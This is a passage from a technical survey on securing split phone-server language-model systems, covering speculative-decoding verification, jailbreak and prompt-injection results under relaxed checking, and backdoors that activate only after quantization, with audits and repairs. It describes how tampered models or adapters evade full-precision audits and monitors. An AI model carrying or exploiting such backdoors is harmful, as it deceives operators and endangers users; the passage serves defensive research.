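**Training the device model to doubt its mistakes.** Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, add a round of training called Gatekeeper, which minimizes

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{correct}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The first term raises the small model's confidence on training examples it gets right, and the second pushes it towards giving every answer the same probability on those it gets wrong. A small *α* makes escalation more selective but lowers the small model's own accuracy, because it pushes the model towards equal probabilities on harder inputs. An escalation rule's score is the share of the possible improvement over random escalation that it achieves. Gatekeeper raised this score about sevenfold on one set of school science questions and about tenfold on another.

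Rabanser and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs, and there is little reason to expect Gatekeeper to stop them. It trains the model to give low confidence to its mistakes on training data, but an attacker can use the retrained model's gradients to search for mistakes it makes with high confidence. EdgeBoost offers some indirect evidence. Its developers had adjusted its confidence scores to differ from its actual accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points, down from 14.8, but Gu and colleagues still pushed almost every image below the threshold. That attack lowered confidence, whereas a test of Gatekeeper would need one designed to raise it. Developers could add attacked inputs to the training data, but this would have the drawbacks of adversarial training.

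A separate model, rather than the device model's own confidence, could decide where each input goes. But this separate model also reads the input, so an attacker can fool it too. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that send a query to the wrong model or to one the attacker has chosen. The paper's defence, SARD, trains the separate model on the worst small changes to each input. SARD has a guarantee about what the training converges to, but it does not certify the decision on any particular image.

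If the rule that decides which inputs to send to the server runs on the phone, an attacker can extract it and design inputs to evade it. Running the rule on the server instead means the phone must send every input, which gives up the bandwidth savings and privacy benefits. An operator can avoid both problems with a rule that ignores the input's content, such as always checking a face scan that authorizes a large payment. Even an attacker who knows this rule can't evade it by changing pixels.

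The device can also send a fixed share of inputs to the server at random. If random choice replaced the threshold, an attacker could neither prevent an input from being sent nor force the device to send it, but ordinary users would get worse answers. EdgeBoost would be about 81.9% accurate if it sent a random 46% of photographs, compared with 89.8% when it sends the doubtful ones. It makes more sense to keep the threshold and also send a random sample of the inputs that the device answers confidently.

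Suppose the device sends the server 5% of its confident answers, chosen unpredictably. Each confident mistake then has a 5% chance of reaching the server, even if the attacker knows the percentage. After 60 mistakes, the chance that at least one has reached the server is about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). These checks help against a long campaign, but an attacker who needs only one mistake has a 95% chance of avoiding them.

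Even a sampled mistake may go uncorrected. In Hao and colleagues' test, the server model was right on only about two fifths of the device model's mistakes under plain PGD. At that rate, sampling 5% of the mistakes would correct about 2% of them. The device also chooses the sample, and malware on the phone would rig that choice.

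## Experiments on servers that check a device's text token by token

Escalation leaves the device's confident answers unchecked, whereas speculative decoding adds a drafted token to the text only after the server has checked it. The device usually runs a much smaller model related to the server model, rather than a compressed copy of it.

Because one run of the server model can check several tokens, the server can need far fewer runs. On one set of language tasks, *SPADE* (2026) needed 30 runs of the server model on average, compared with 133 when the server worked alone.

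### The acceptance rule

Let *p*(*x*) be the device's probability for a drafted token *x*, and *q*(*x*) the server's. The server accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities

$$r(x) = \frac{\max(0,\, q(x) - p(x))}{\sum_{y} \max(0,\, q(y) - p(y))}$$

If the server accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token of its own from the same pass. A draft of five tokens therefore produces one to six tokens.

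Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The device gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the server gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The device proposes A 90% of the time, and the server accepts it with probability 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3, so A appears in the text 30% of the time. Another 60% of the time, the device proposes A but the server rejects it and replaces it with B, the only token to which the server gives a higher probability than the device does. The device proposes B the remaining 10% of the time, and the server always accepts it. B therefore appears 70% of the time, and the output matches the server's probabilities exactly.

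This works for any *p* and *q*. Accepted drafts supply each token with probability min(*p*, *q*), and replacements add the remaining probability needed to reach *q*. A poor device model lowers only the acceptance rate, which is 40% in the example. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) notes that, in general, this rate is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models, where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

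An attacker who controls only the prompt can change *p* and *q* but cannot make the output's distribution differ from *q*. Exact checking therefore stops attacks that work only on the device model. If the 16-bit model had checked the 4-bit copy's drafts in the earlier suffix experiment, the share of harmful answers would have fallen from 46.2% to 32.6%. Exact checking cannot reduce it further, because the 16-bit model itself produces harmful answers at that rate.

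### A device that misreports its probabilities

The acceptance rule uses *p*, which the server must get from the device. In Yang and colleagues' bandwidth-saving protocol, the device reports only the probability of each drafted token. After a rejection, the server sends back its own most likely tokens, and the device normally uses them to choose the replacement. The server therefore relies on the device both to report *p* and to choose the replacement.

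Suppose the device in the example still proposes A 90% of the time but reports probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the same as the server's. Every ratio is 1, so the server accepts every draft, and A appears 90% of the time instead of 30%. The device does not need *q* to do this, because a lower reported probability always makes acceptance more likely. If it proposes A every time and reports a probability of 0.01, A appears every time.

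The server could recompute *p* with its own copy of the device model, but this wouldn't be enough, because the device could report *p* truthfully and still not draw its tokens at random. If it always proposes B and truthfully reports 0.1, the server always accepts, and B appears 100% of the time instead of 70%. The guarantee therefore requires the device to draw tokens at random according to *p* as well as report *p* truthfully. A compromised phone can show its own user anything, so this matters most when somebody trusts a text because the server approved it.

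Even an honest device can break the guarantee by rounding the probabilities it reports. *Quantize-Sample-and-Verify* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that some earlier systems drew a token from the exact probabilities, then rounded them to save bandwidth. If the device in the example draws from 0.9 and 0.1 but sends 1 and 0, A appears 27% of the time instead of 30%. The paper's solution is to round first and then draw from the rounded probabilities, so that the reported *p* is the probability the device actually used.

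A server can avoid the problem by choosing its own token and accepting the device's draft only if the two match. Many systems always use the most likely token, which for the server here is B. The server accepts B and replaces A with B, whatever probabilities the device reports. A server that draws tokens at random can compare the draft with its own random draw, as in *ReAnchor* (2026), and the text still follows *q*. A dishonest device can then slow the system down but cannot change the text the server approves.

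When the server draws at random, this protection slows generation somewhat. In the example, the drafts would match 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), compared with 40% under the standard rule. Even two identical models with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would match only 82% of the time, because they draw separately.

### Relaxed checking under attack

Operators can gain speed by accepting tokens that are close to, but not exactly, what the server would have written. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested six such rules on attack prompts. One adds a constant to the acceptance probability. Another accepts the server's second choice if its score is close enough to that of the first. Three others relax the check based on how similar the two models' probabilities are, how confident the device model is, or how uncertain the server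 model is. The sixth decides for each token whether to trust the device model or defer to the server, much like an escalation rule.

They also prove a formula for the output of any such rule. If the server accepts token *x* with probability *a*(*x*) and draws replacements from *r*, the text contains *x* with probability

$$p(x)\,a(x) + \Big(1 - \sum_{y} p(y)\,a(y)\Big)\, r(x)$$

In the example, adding 0.2 to A's acceptance probability raises it from 0.33 to 0.53. A then appears 48% of the time instead of 30%, so the output moves partway back toward the device model's. The formula also covers a device that misreports its probabilities, if *p* stands for how often the device actually proposes each token.

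Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the server model's advantage each system kept:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{system's score} - \text{device model's score}}{\text{server model's score} - \text{device model's score}}$$

A retention of 1 means the system does as well as the server model, and 0 means it does no better than the device model. The experiments used a pair of Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and a pair of Llama 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion. The security tests used 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections, in which instructions inserted into the input are meant to redirect the model. The score was the share of attacks that failed. The relaxed results are averages over the six rules, each tested at settings from cautious to aggressive. The "strict start" columns show the same rules with an exact check on the first token only.

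| Test | Qwen3, exact | Qwen3, relaxed | Qwen3, strict start | Llama 3, exact | Llama 3, relaxed | Llama 3, strict start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 1.02 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Prompt injections | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Programming | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Maths problems | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Exact checking should give a retention of 1, and most values are close to that. Rounding differences between computations, or inconsistent scoring by the language model that judged the attacks, could explain the shortfalls.

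Relaxed checking reduced security more than usefulness. The larger Qwen3 model resisted 89.5% of the jailbreaks by itself and the smaller one 19.5%, so a retention of 0.78 means resisting about 74%. This raised the jailbreak success rate from 10.5% to about 26%. For prompt injections, the success rate rose from 18% to about 42%. Accuracy on maths problems fell only from 93% to 90%, so an operator who tested the system on ordinary tasks would have noticed little change.

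Security scores also began to fall earlier, often when the server accepted about 30% of the drafted tokens, while scores on ordinary tasks typically stayed near their starting level until about 70%. The attackers didn't need to know the checking rule, because the prompts came from existing collections or used standard methods.

In return, relaxed checking gave the operator surprisingly little extra speed on ordinary work. With exact checking, the Qwen3 pair solved maths problems 1.81 times as fast as the server model alone, and relaxed checking raised this to 1.82. On programming, the speed-up rose from 1.65 to 1.76. It rose much more on jailbreak prompts, from 1.05 to 1.54, because the two models disagree most there and relaxed checking saves time by accepting tokens that an exact check would reject. For a service whose users mostly send ordinary requests, this looks like a poor trade-off,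 although some rules and settings did better than the average.

### Why the first tokens matter most

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on how much relaxed checking can change a system's average score:

$$|\text{change in score}| \;\le\; \sum_{t} D_t\, I_t$$

*D*ₜ is the total variation distance between the system's output and the server's probabilities at position *t*. *I*ₜ is the most that the choice of token at that position can change the expected final score.

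Suppose a reply stays harmless 99% of the time if it opens with a refusal and 30% of the time if it opens by agreeing. Then *I* is 0.69 for the first token. In the example with the added constant, *D* was 0.18, and a shift of that size at the first token could raise the share of harmful replies by up to 12 percentage points (0.18 × 0.69). Fifty tokens into a refusal, the same shift would do almost no damage, because hardly any single token would change the outcome. In a maths solution, however, a wrong digit at almost any point can spoil the answer.

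Their measurements fit this account. They estimated *I* at a position by trying several likely tokens there, having the server model finish the text several times for each, and comparing the average scores. On security tests, *I* was high for the first few tokens and then low, while on programming and maths it was spread more evenly. *D* was also largest at the start of a reply.

Their remedy, SecureSD, uses the exact rule for the first few tokens and the relaxed rule for the rest. For Qwen3, applying the exact rule to just the first token restored jailbreak resistance to the server's level. Llama 3 needed four tokens, which raised its retention from 0.68 to about 1.00 with almost no change in speed. Prompt injections were harder to stop. With the exact rule applied to four tokens, retention rose to about 0.91 for Qwen3 and 0.90 for Llama 3.

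An attacker who knows about SecureSD can try to delay the harmful part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 prompt injections that made the model repeat the original question first, applying the exact rule to the first 12 tokens. The Qwen3 server model alone resisted 62.5% of these attacks, compared with 60.5% for SecureSD and 41.5% for relaxed checking. For Llama 3, the figures were 58%, 55% and 36%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when an answer opens in the server's style, the device's later drafts fit less well, so the server rejects more of them. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one way of delaying the harmful text, and an attacker could search for prompts that work against SecureSD specifically. Applying the exact rule to every token leaves no later tokens under a relaxed rule, and it was nearly as fast on the ordinary tests.

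### Attacks that make the server reject the drafts

Exact checking prevents an attacker from using the device model to change the text, but the attacker can still make the system slower. If the server accepts each token with the same probability *a*, a draft of *k* tokens yields an average of

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k$$

tokens per server pass. For five-token drafts, this is 4.7 tokens at an acceptance rate of 90% and only 1.7 at 40%.

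Three studies from 2026 search for a short suffix that lowers the acceptance rate. *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate 20-token suffix to each prompt. The suffix makes the drafted tokens less likely under the server model while limiting changes to the server's own predictions. Across five drafting methods, the speed-up fell by about half. There is reason for some caution about the timings, because one method had a speed-up of 3.26 before the suffix was added, more than it could provide by itself at 2.48 tokens per server pass. Tokens per pass, which fell by 27% to 29% on average, are a safer measure.

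Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, added the same suffix to many prompts. On maths problems, the average time per answer rose by 62.3%, from 26 to 42 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. On programming tasks, the time more than doubled, and the share of correct programs fell from 82.9% to 68.3%. The programming answers also became about two thirds longer, judging by the reported times and speeds.

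The exact rule still held in these cases. The text followed the server's probabilities for the prompt it received, but that prompt now included the suffix, which can change the server's answer too. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) studied this more closely by placing the suffix inside the content the model processes, as a publisher might hide one in a news article to make it more expensive to summarize. In the strongest case, the server needed 3.2 times as many passes per token, but the summaries' quality score also fell from 24.2 to 9.7. With random sampling, some attacks made the system slower than the server model alone.

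When Jones and colleagues penalized changes to the server's answers, most of the lost accuracy on maths problems returned, but 66% to 95% of the reduction in tokens per pass disappeared. Most of the slowdown had therefore come from changing what the server wrote. The exception was the setup closest to a phone, which used a separate small draft model. There, one type of suffix still cut tokens per pass by 12% to 16%, apparently by changing the draft model's predictions. Those suffixes also worked almost as well on another server model that used the same draft model, which is a concern if attackers can extract the draft model from a phone.

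All three groups tested their attacks in data-centre conditions, without a network between the models. Over a network, each failed draft also wastes a round trip. Suppose a server pass and a round trip take 50 milliseconds each, and drafting time is negligible. At four tokens per round, the system needs 25 milliseconds per token. If an attack cuts this to 1.5 tokens per round, the system needs 67 milliseconds per token, which is slower than the 50 milliseconds the server would need by itself. The operator can limit the damage by switching to the server alone when acceptance drops, but this gives up the savings from drafting, which is what the attacker wanted.

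A low acceptance rate could also be used to flag jailbreak prompts, since the device's drafts on them match the server model so poorly. But acceptance also falls for harmless reasons, such as when the device has information that the server lacks.

### When the server lacks the user's context

To check a draft properly, the server needs the full input the device model received. *PipeSD* (2026) lists privacy as an advantage of drafting on the device, because a phone can upload some tasks and keep others, but this protects only the tasks that stay on the phone. If the phone uploads a request without the user's messages or notes that the device model used, the server checks the draft against a different prompt.

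Suppose a user asks for a dinner suggestion, and the phone drafts "Gino's" because the user's history shows they like the place. The device model gives the name a probability of 0.6, and the server model, which has never seen the history, gives it 0.001. Under the exact rule, the server accepts the name about once in 600 tries. In *SpecSteer* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the exact rule accepted only 29% to 40% of the drafted tokens on three personalized writing tasks with Qwen3 models. The system was slightly slower than the server alone, and its text was no more personal.

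SpecSteer instead compares the server with the device model's probability *p*₀ when the device model does *not* see the private history. It accepts a token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{q(x)}{\lambda\, p_0(x)}\right)$$

where *λ* sets how strict the check is. If the device model without the history also gives "Gino's" a probability of 0.001, then at *λ* = 0.5 the server always accepts the name. If *p*₀ is 0.2, the small model finds the token plausible even without the history while the server does not, which suggests an ordinary mistake. The server then accepts it only 1% of the time. After a rejection, the system adjusts the server's scores by the difference that the history made to the device model's scores, so the replacement can still be personal.

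With *λ* = 0.5, acceptance rose to 53–57% and the system ran 1.74 times as fast as the server alone. With *λ* = 0.1, it ran 2.36 times as fast, with slightly lower quality. In review writing at *λ* = 0.5, the system's text scored 33.0 for word overlap with the user's real text, compared with 31.2 for the server without the history and 23.2 for the device model with the history.

This rule gives up the exact guarantee, and with it a useful protection against hidden instructions. Suppose an attacker sends the user a message containing such instructions, and the device model reads it as part of the private history. Under the exact rule, the instructions would have no effect, because the output would follow a server model that never received the message. SpecSteer is designed to tolerate tokens that only the private history can explain, and planted instructions could produce such tokens. Lv and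 colleagues tested noisy and poorly retrieved histories, which are a much easier case than hostile ones.

Withholding the history doesn't hide everything either, because the server has to receive the drafted tokens, including "Gino's". In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further and send the server numerical representations of the prompt instead of its text. The server still receives the reply's tokens to check them, and they offer no formal guarantee that it cannot reconstruct the prompt. The device also rounds and filters the scores and draws the final token itself, so they call the method "approximately target-preserving rather than strictly distribution-preserving".

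## Experiments on models tampered with to misbehave only after compression

Most of the attacks described so far exploit unintended differences between the two models. An attacker who supplies the model can create such differences deliberately, so that the model behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once somebody quantizes it for a phone. The attacker doesn't need access to the phone, and in some versions of the attack users don't have to send unusual inputs.

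### Many models, one compressed copy

Rounding makes this possible because it discards information. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.20. A neuron with weights 0.70, −0.34 and 0.16 therefore has the same 4-bit copy as one with weights 0.70, −0.26 and 0.24. When all three inputs are 1, the two neurons give 0.52 and 0.68 at full precision, and their shared copy gives 0.60. Suppose the network does something harmful whenever this value exceeds 0.55. With the first neuron, the network is harmless at full precision but harmful after compression, because rounding raises the value from 0.52 to 0.60.

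An attacker can therefore start with a compressed model that misbehaves and search the full-precision models that round to it for one that behaves well. The largest weight has to stay fixed because it sets the grid's spacing, but the others can move within their grid cells. The attacker only has to guess which common quantization method the victim will use.

As with DIVA, server-only replay and an execution check miss the misbehaviour, and so does an audit of the full-precision model. Live comparison exposes it, provided the server runs the full-precision version of the same model.

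### From image classifiers to language models

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, built image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular mark in the input sets off. The mark was a small white square in the corner of the picture, which was meant to make the model give one chosen label. These are the shares of marked CIFAR-10 images that got that label:

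| Network | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |

With ten classes, chance would give about 10%. The attack on VGG16 failed at 8 bits, but the attack on ResNet18 worked, even though the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 93.3% at full precision to 91.4% at 8 bits. The full-precision and 8-bit versions must have disagreed on at least 88% of the marked images. In another experiment, the attacker picked a single photograph for the quantized model to mislabel. With ResNet18 at 8 bits, this worked for nine of ten photographs. An audit would be very unlikely to include the photograph the attacker picked.

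Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended the attack to language models. Their tampered version of StarCoder-3b, a model that writes programs, produced secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision and in 2.8% after 8-bit quantization. The untampered model scored 70.5%, so a developer choosing between them on full-precision security tests would have picked the dangerous one. (The tests covered four types of Python vulnerability.)

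That attack relied on simple rounding, where the attacker can calculate exactly which weights compress to the same copy. Some variants of GGUF, a file format many people use to run language models on their own computers, search for the best scale for each small block of weights, which makes an exact calculation infeasible. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that approximate ranges were enough for the attack to work. Across nine GGUF variants, they report differences between the full-precision and quantized models of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for planted content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Volunteers often compress models into this format and share the results, so an honest volunteer can activate the attack without knowing it.

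The damage can be more direct when a model operates software. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) tampered with models that call tools, such as a function that sends data to another service. On test inputs containing the trigger, the models never made the attacker's call at full precision, but made it 76% to 100% of the time after quantization with whichever of three methods most favoured the attacker. In one demonstration, two servers loaded identical files from disk. The one running at 16 bits behaved normally, while the one that quantized the weights to 4 bits made the attacker's call on every test.

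Running standard backdoor detectors on the compressed copy may not help. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that 8-bit quantization cut such detectors' combined detection rate on ordinary backdoors from 20% to 0%, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

### An adapter that attacks a trusted model

In all of these cases the attacker produced the whole model. Li and colleagues studied a malicious adapter, a small file of extra weights, which is harder to guard against because the victim gets the base model from a trusted source and only the adapter from the attacker. The attacker can't choose how the base model's weights round, so they train the adapter to react to the changes that quantization makes in the base model.

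Li and colleagues tested three adapters: one that labels messages safe or unsafe, one that classifies the tone of financial text, and one that picks which function to call. The table gives the share of target inputs for which the adapter made the decision the attacker wanted, such as "safe" for a request about a controlled substance.

| Task | Full precision | Five 4-bit methods | New settings of three of them | 8-bit |
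|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 7.33% | 47.67–94.00% | 24.67–94.33% | 12.20% |
| Financial tone | 1.33% | 94.33–100% | 39.00–99.67% | 15.67% |
| Function choice | 0% | 88.00–97.60% | 32.80–96.00% | 12.05% |

In content moderation, the malicious adapter looked no worse at full precision than the harmless one the attacker started from, which made the same wrong decision on 7.33% of target inputs. On other inputs, the malicious adapter's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 91.24% at full precision and at least 94.07% at 4 bits. The attack was less well hidden in function choice. With the simplest rounding method, the malicious adapter's score on ordinary requests fell to 84.90%, compared with 98.81% for the harmless adapter. An ordinary test of the quantized system would probably reveal this drop.

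The attack weakened when the victim's settings differed from those used in training, but it rarely disappeared. With 4-bit GGUF, which the attacker had not trained for, it succeeded on 44.00% of target inputs for financial tone and 55.20% for function choice. At 8 bits, the moderation adapter produced the attacker's chosen decision only 5.5 percentage points more often than the harmless adapter. Rounding to 8 bits changes the base model much less than rounding to 4 bits, and the attacker had trained only on 4-bit versions, so this result doesn't show how well an attack built for 8 bits would work.

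### The paired audit

In Li and colleagues' paired audit, the defender sorts the labelled test inputs, called probes, into groups and runs them through both versions of the system. For each group *c*, the audit computes

$$H_c = \frac{\text{probes answered acceptably before quantization but not after}}{\text{all probes in group } c}$$

and rejects the combination if *H*₍c₎ exceeds a chosen tolerance *δ*₍c₎ in any group.

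Suppose the "unsafe" group has 60 messages, and the system labels 55 of them correctly at full precision. After quantization, it labels 20 of those 55 "safe" but corrects three of its five earlier mistakes. The corrections don't offset the new errors, so *H* is 20/60, or 0.33. With a tolerance of 0.125, which allows at most seven new errors in 60, the adapter fails the audit.

Li and colleagues ran the audit on 100 batches of probes for each of the 15 combinations of task and 4-bit method, with 60 probes per group. It rejected the malicious adapter in every batch for 14 combinations and in 99% of batches for the other. It wrongly rejected the harmless adapter in 4% of batches for one combination, 1% for another and none for the rest.

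These results are very good, but they depend on the probes. Probes are grouped by their correct labels, so in content moderation all unsafe messages form one group, whatever their topic. If only six of the group's 60 probes concern controlled substances and the attack changes all six, *H* is 0.10 and the adapter passes. If none concern controlled substances, the audit cannot detect the attack. For function choice, the probes covered only the eight most frequent eligible functions, so an attack on a rarer one would go undetected.

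The tolerances could also let weaker attacks go undetected. Li and colleagues set them at 0.5 for financial tone and function choice, which allows up to half of a group's answers to be wrong. An attack that succeeds on 32.80% of its targets, the lowest rate for function choice with new settings, would probably pass even if every probe in the group were a target. They measured detection only with the five configurations the attacker had trained for.

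Smaller groups, sorted by topic as well as label, and lower tolerances would both help. But the defender would need more labelled probes, would reject more harmless adapters, and would still have to anticipate the attacker's topic. A backdoor that needs a trigger, such as the white square, defeats the audit even if the probes cover every topic, because ordinary probes don't contain the trigger.

Comparing outputs during live use doesn't require anyone to guess which inputs the attack targets. If the server ran the full-precision base with the same adapter, the two systems would disagree on at least 40% of the target inputs in content moderation with the least favourable of the five methods, and at least 87% with the most favourable. Those disagreements would cluster on one topic, which should make them easier to notice among the false alarms than isolated adversarial images. However, the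 operator would learn of the attack only after it had affected some users.

### Removing the behaviour

Further training on trusted examples works well when the defender has them. Li and colleagues retrained the malicious adapters on the quantized base model with up to 256 examples each. The attack's average success rate across the five methods fell from 75.34% to 5.93% for content moderation and to below 1% for the other two tasks. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights did little, leaving success rates between 67.73% and 98.53%. Hong and colleagues found something similar in 2021: retraining removed their image backdoor, but adding random noise to the weights did not. But attackers can prepare for retraining. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, cite an attack called Q-Misalign whose effects persist after further adaptation.

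Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a repair that needs no retraining. It moves each weight *W* slightly away from the value *Q*(*W*) that it rounds to, then quantizes again:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,\big(Q(W) - W\big)$$

In the example neuron, rounding raises 0.16 to 0.20. With *α* = 0.3, the repair lowers 0.16 to 0.148, which rounds to 0.10. It also lowers −0.34 to −0.352, which rounds to −0.40. The repaired copy gives 0.40 for the inputs 1, 1 and 1, below the harmful level of 0.55. Weights near a grid point round as before, so the repair changes the rounded values of only the weights with the largest rounding errors.

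On Gemma-2B, a small language model that an attacker had trained to insert a brand name, the repair cut the share of 8-bit replies containing the name from 92.9% to 0.07%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about one percentage point. With one 4-bit method, the repair worked equally well against the attack, but the MMLU score fell from 38.9% to 31.9%, a large drop for a model that was already weak.

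Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects this repair and plants very large weights to stretch the quantization grid. On Gemma-2B, the repair still reduced how often the brand name appeared from 89.7% to 0.33%. On an 8-bit image classifier, it cut the attack's success rate from 91.87% to 7.96%. Even before the repair, the large weights had lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model from 90.23% to 61.23%. The repair was less effective on the 4-bit version, where the attack's success rate fell from 50.10% to 20.30%.

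Yang and colleagues' repair barely reduced the success rate of a different large-weight attack, by Zhan and colleagues. This attack widens the grid spacing so much that many other weights round to zero. In tests by Seo and colleagues, quantization raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 68.17%. The rate was 65.58% with the repair and 69.42% with QuantGuard, a method that changes rounding decisions. The formula suggests why the repair fails. If *W* rounds to zero, then *W*′ is (1 + *α*)*W*, which may also round to zero. For example, with *α* = 0.3 and a grid spacing of 2, a weight of 0.70 becomes 0.91, which still rounds to zero.

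Seo and colleagues' own method, ReQOR, adds a correction to each layer's output without changing the quantized weights. It feeds the same values to the full-precision and quantized versions of a layer, using text that the quantized model generates from 50 harmless prompts. It then finds the main directions in which the two outputs differ and restores the full-precision result in those directions. Against Zhan and colleagues' attack, the complete correction reduced the success rate to 0.33%, and a smaller one to 6.92%.

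Only the smaller correction makes sense on a phone. It raised the average size of the quantized models from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, while the complete correction raised it to 4.90 GiB. The same models take up 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits. A phone with room for the complete correction could therefore run the 16-bit model instead.

Nobody has yet tested ReQOR against an attacker who expects it. Seo and colleagues note that such an attacker could try to keep the two versions' outputs close on harmless text. With a backdoor that has a rare trigger, the outputs might stay close anyway, because the 50 prompts would be unlikely to contain the trigger.

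### Signing and rebuilding the compressed file

A developer's digital signature lets anyone who downloads a full-precision model confirm that nobody has altered the file, but it doesn't cover compressed copies. The developer signs a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and the compressed file has a different hash. Whoever made the compressed file can sign it too, but this proves only who signed it, and a dishonest volunteer could sign a tampered copy. To confirm that the compressed file was made faithfully from the signed one, somebody has to repeat the compression and get the same result, bit for bit.

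In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether outsiders could rebuild the model files in the 200 most downloaded GGUF collections on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 collections that contained model files, none recorded everything needed to do so. Nineteen gave the version of the compression software, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point settings used for the build.

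Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. The published information was enough to rebuild only one. Seven matched exactly on a standard PC processor once they supplied two missing details: which parts of the model get extra bits, and whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. On an Arm processor, five matched. Rebuilding a file also requires the publisher's original calibration file, which records how much each weight matters. When they recomputed a calibration file from the same text, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights came out different.

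Accepting near matches would be risky. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could make about two million small edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and hide them among the differences that honest rebuilds produce. By changing only the weights for a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

They therefore recommend making exact rebuilds possible. One compiler setting produced identical files on both types of processor they tested, with no measurable loss of quality, and they want it to be the default. They also recommend that the compression software record its version and build settings, and that whoever compresses a model sign a list of its inputs, including the hash of the original and the calibration file. Independent rebuilders would then publish their results in a public log that nobody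 can edit undetected, so ordinary users would not have to repeat the work.

If rebuilding the compressed file from the original model gives an exact match, that rules out tampering during compression. But the original could contain one of the backdoors described earlier, which become active under normal compression, and the files would still match. A company that downloads a compressed model therefore needs both the rebuild and the paired audit, to look for tampering before compression. A company that trains and compresses its own model but adds a downloaded adapter still needs the audit.

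## Tests of methods that check what the device computed

A signed and faithfully rebuilt file shows that the right model reached the phone, but malware can still ignore that model and report any answer. The full-precision model doesn't fit on the phone, so an uncompromised phone reproduces the output of its compressed build rather than the original's. The server therefore needs a copy of that exact build to check execution, and the full model to judge the answer.

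Most published methods address a different situation, in which a customer pays a cloud company to run a large model and suspects it of running a cheaper one. Quantization counts as fraud in that situation, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats running a model at 8 bits instead of the advertised 16 as an attack. An operator who used the same setup would wrongly flag every phone that runs the compressed build as intended. If the compressed build is the reference instead, the results carry over fairly well, since a method that can tell a 4-bit copy from a 16-bit one should also detect most other changes to the model.

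A cloud customer has much less computing power than the company being checked, whereas a phone's operator has more than the phone. The motives also differ. A cloud company cheats to save money, while malware is designed to produce a particular wrong answer and may do extra computation to get it. Some of the methods below depend on the cheater trying to save computation.

### Why an honest device may not match exactly

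Running the same build on the same input can produce different outputs, so a check that requires identical outputs can fail a device that ran the model correctly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one input through a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

Floating-point results depend on the order of additions, which often changes with the batch size (the number of requests processed together). In an analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation to batch sizes changing with server load. A phone usually serves one person, so its results should vary less, but the server has to replay the request at the phone's batch size.

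*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs on Nvidia GPUs matched to the last bit if the GPU model, software, number format and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some routines for integer-quantized weights, in which parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a CPU program that predicts every bit of a language model's computation on several Nvidia chips. A server could use such a program to reproduce a phone chip's calculations, but someone would first have to work out exactly how that chip rounds.

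Integer arithmetic removes part of the problem. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of 131,071 such products (Chen, 2026, *The Integer Alibi*). No layer in the models Chen tested adds up that many, so the sums are exact in any order. Yet when Chen replaced one 8-bit multiplication routine with another on the same graphics card, all 64 replies changed. The differences came from the next step, which multiplies each exact sum by a floating-point scale and rounds the result. When Chen rounded the scales to powers of two, which makes that multiplication exact, all 16 replies in the larger test matched. An exact check therefore needs fixed rules for scaling and rounding as well as integer sums.

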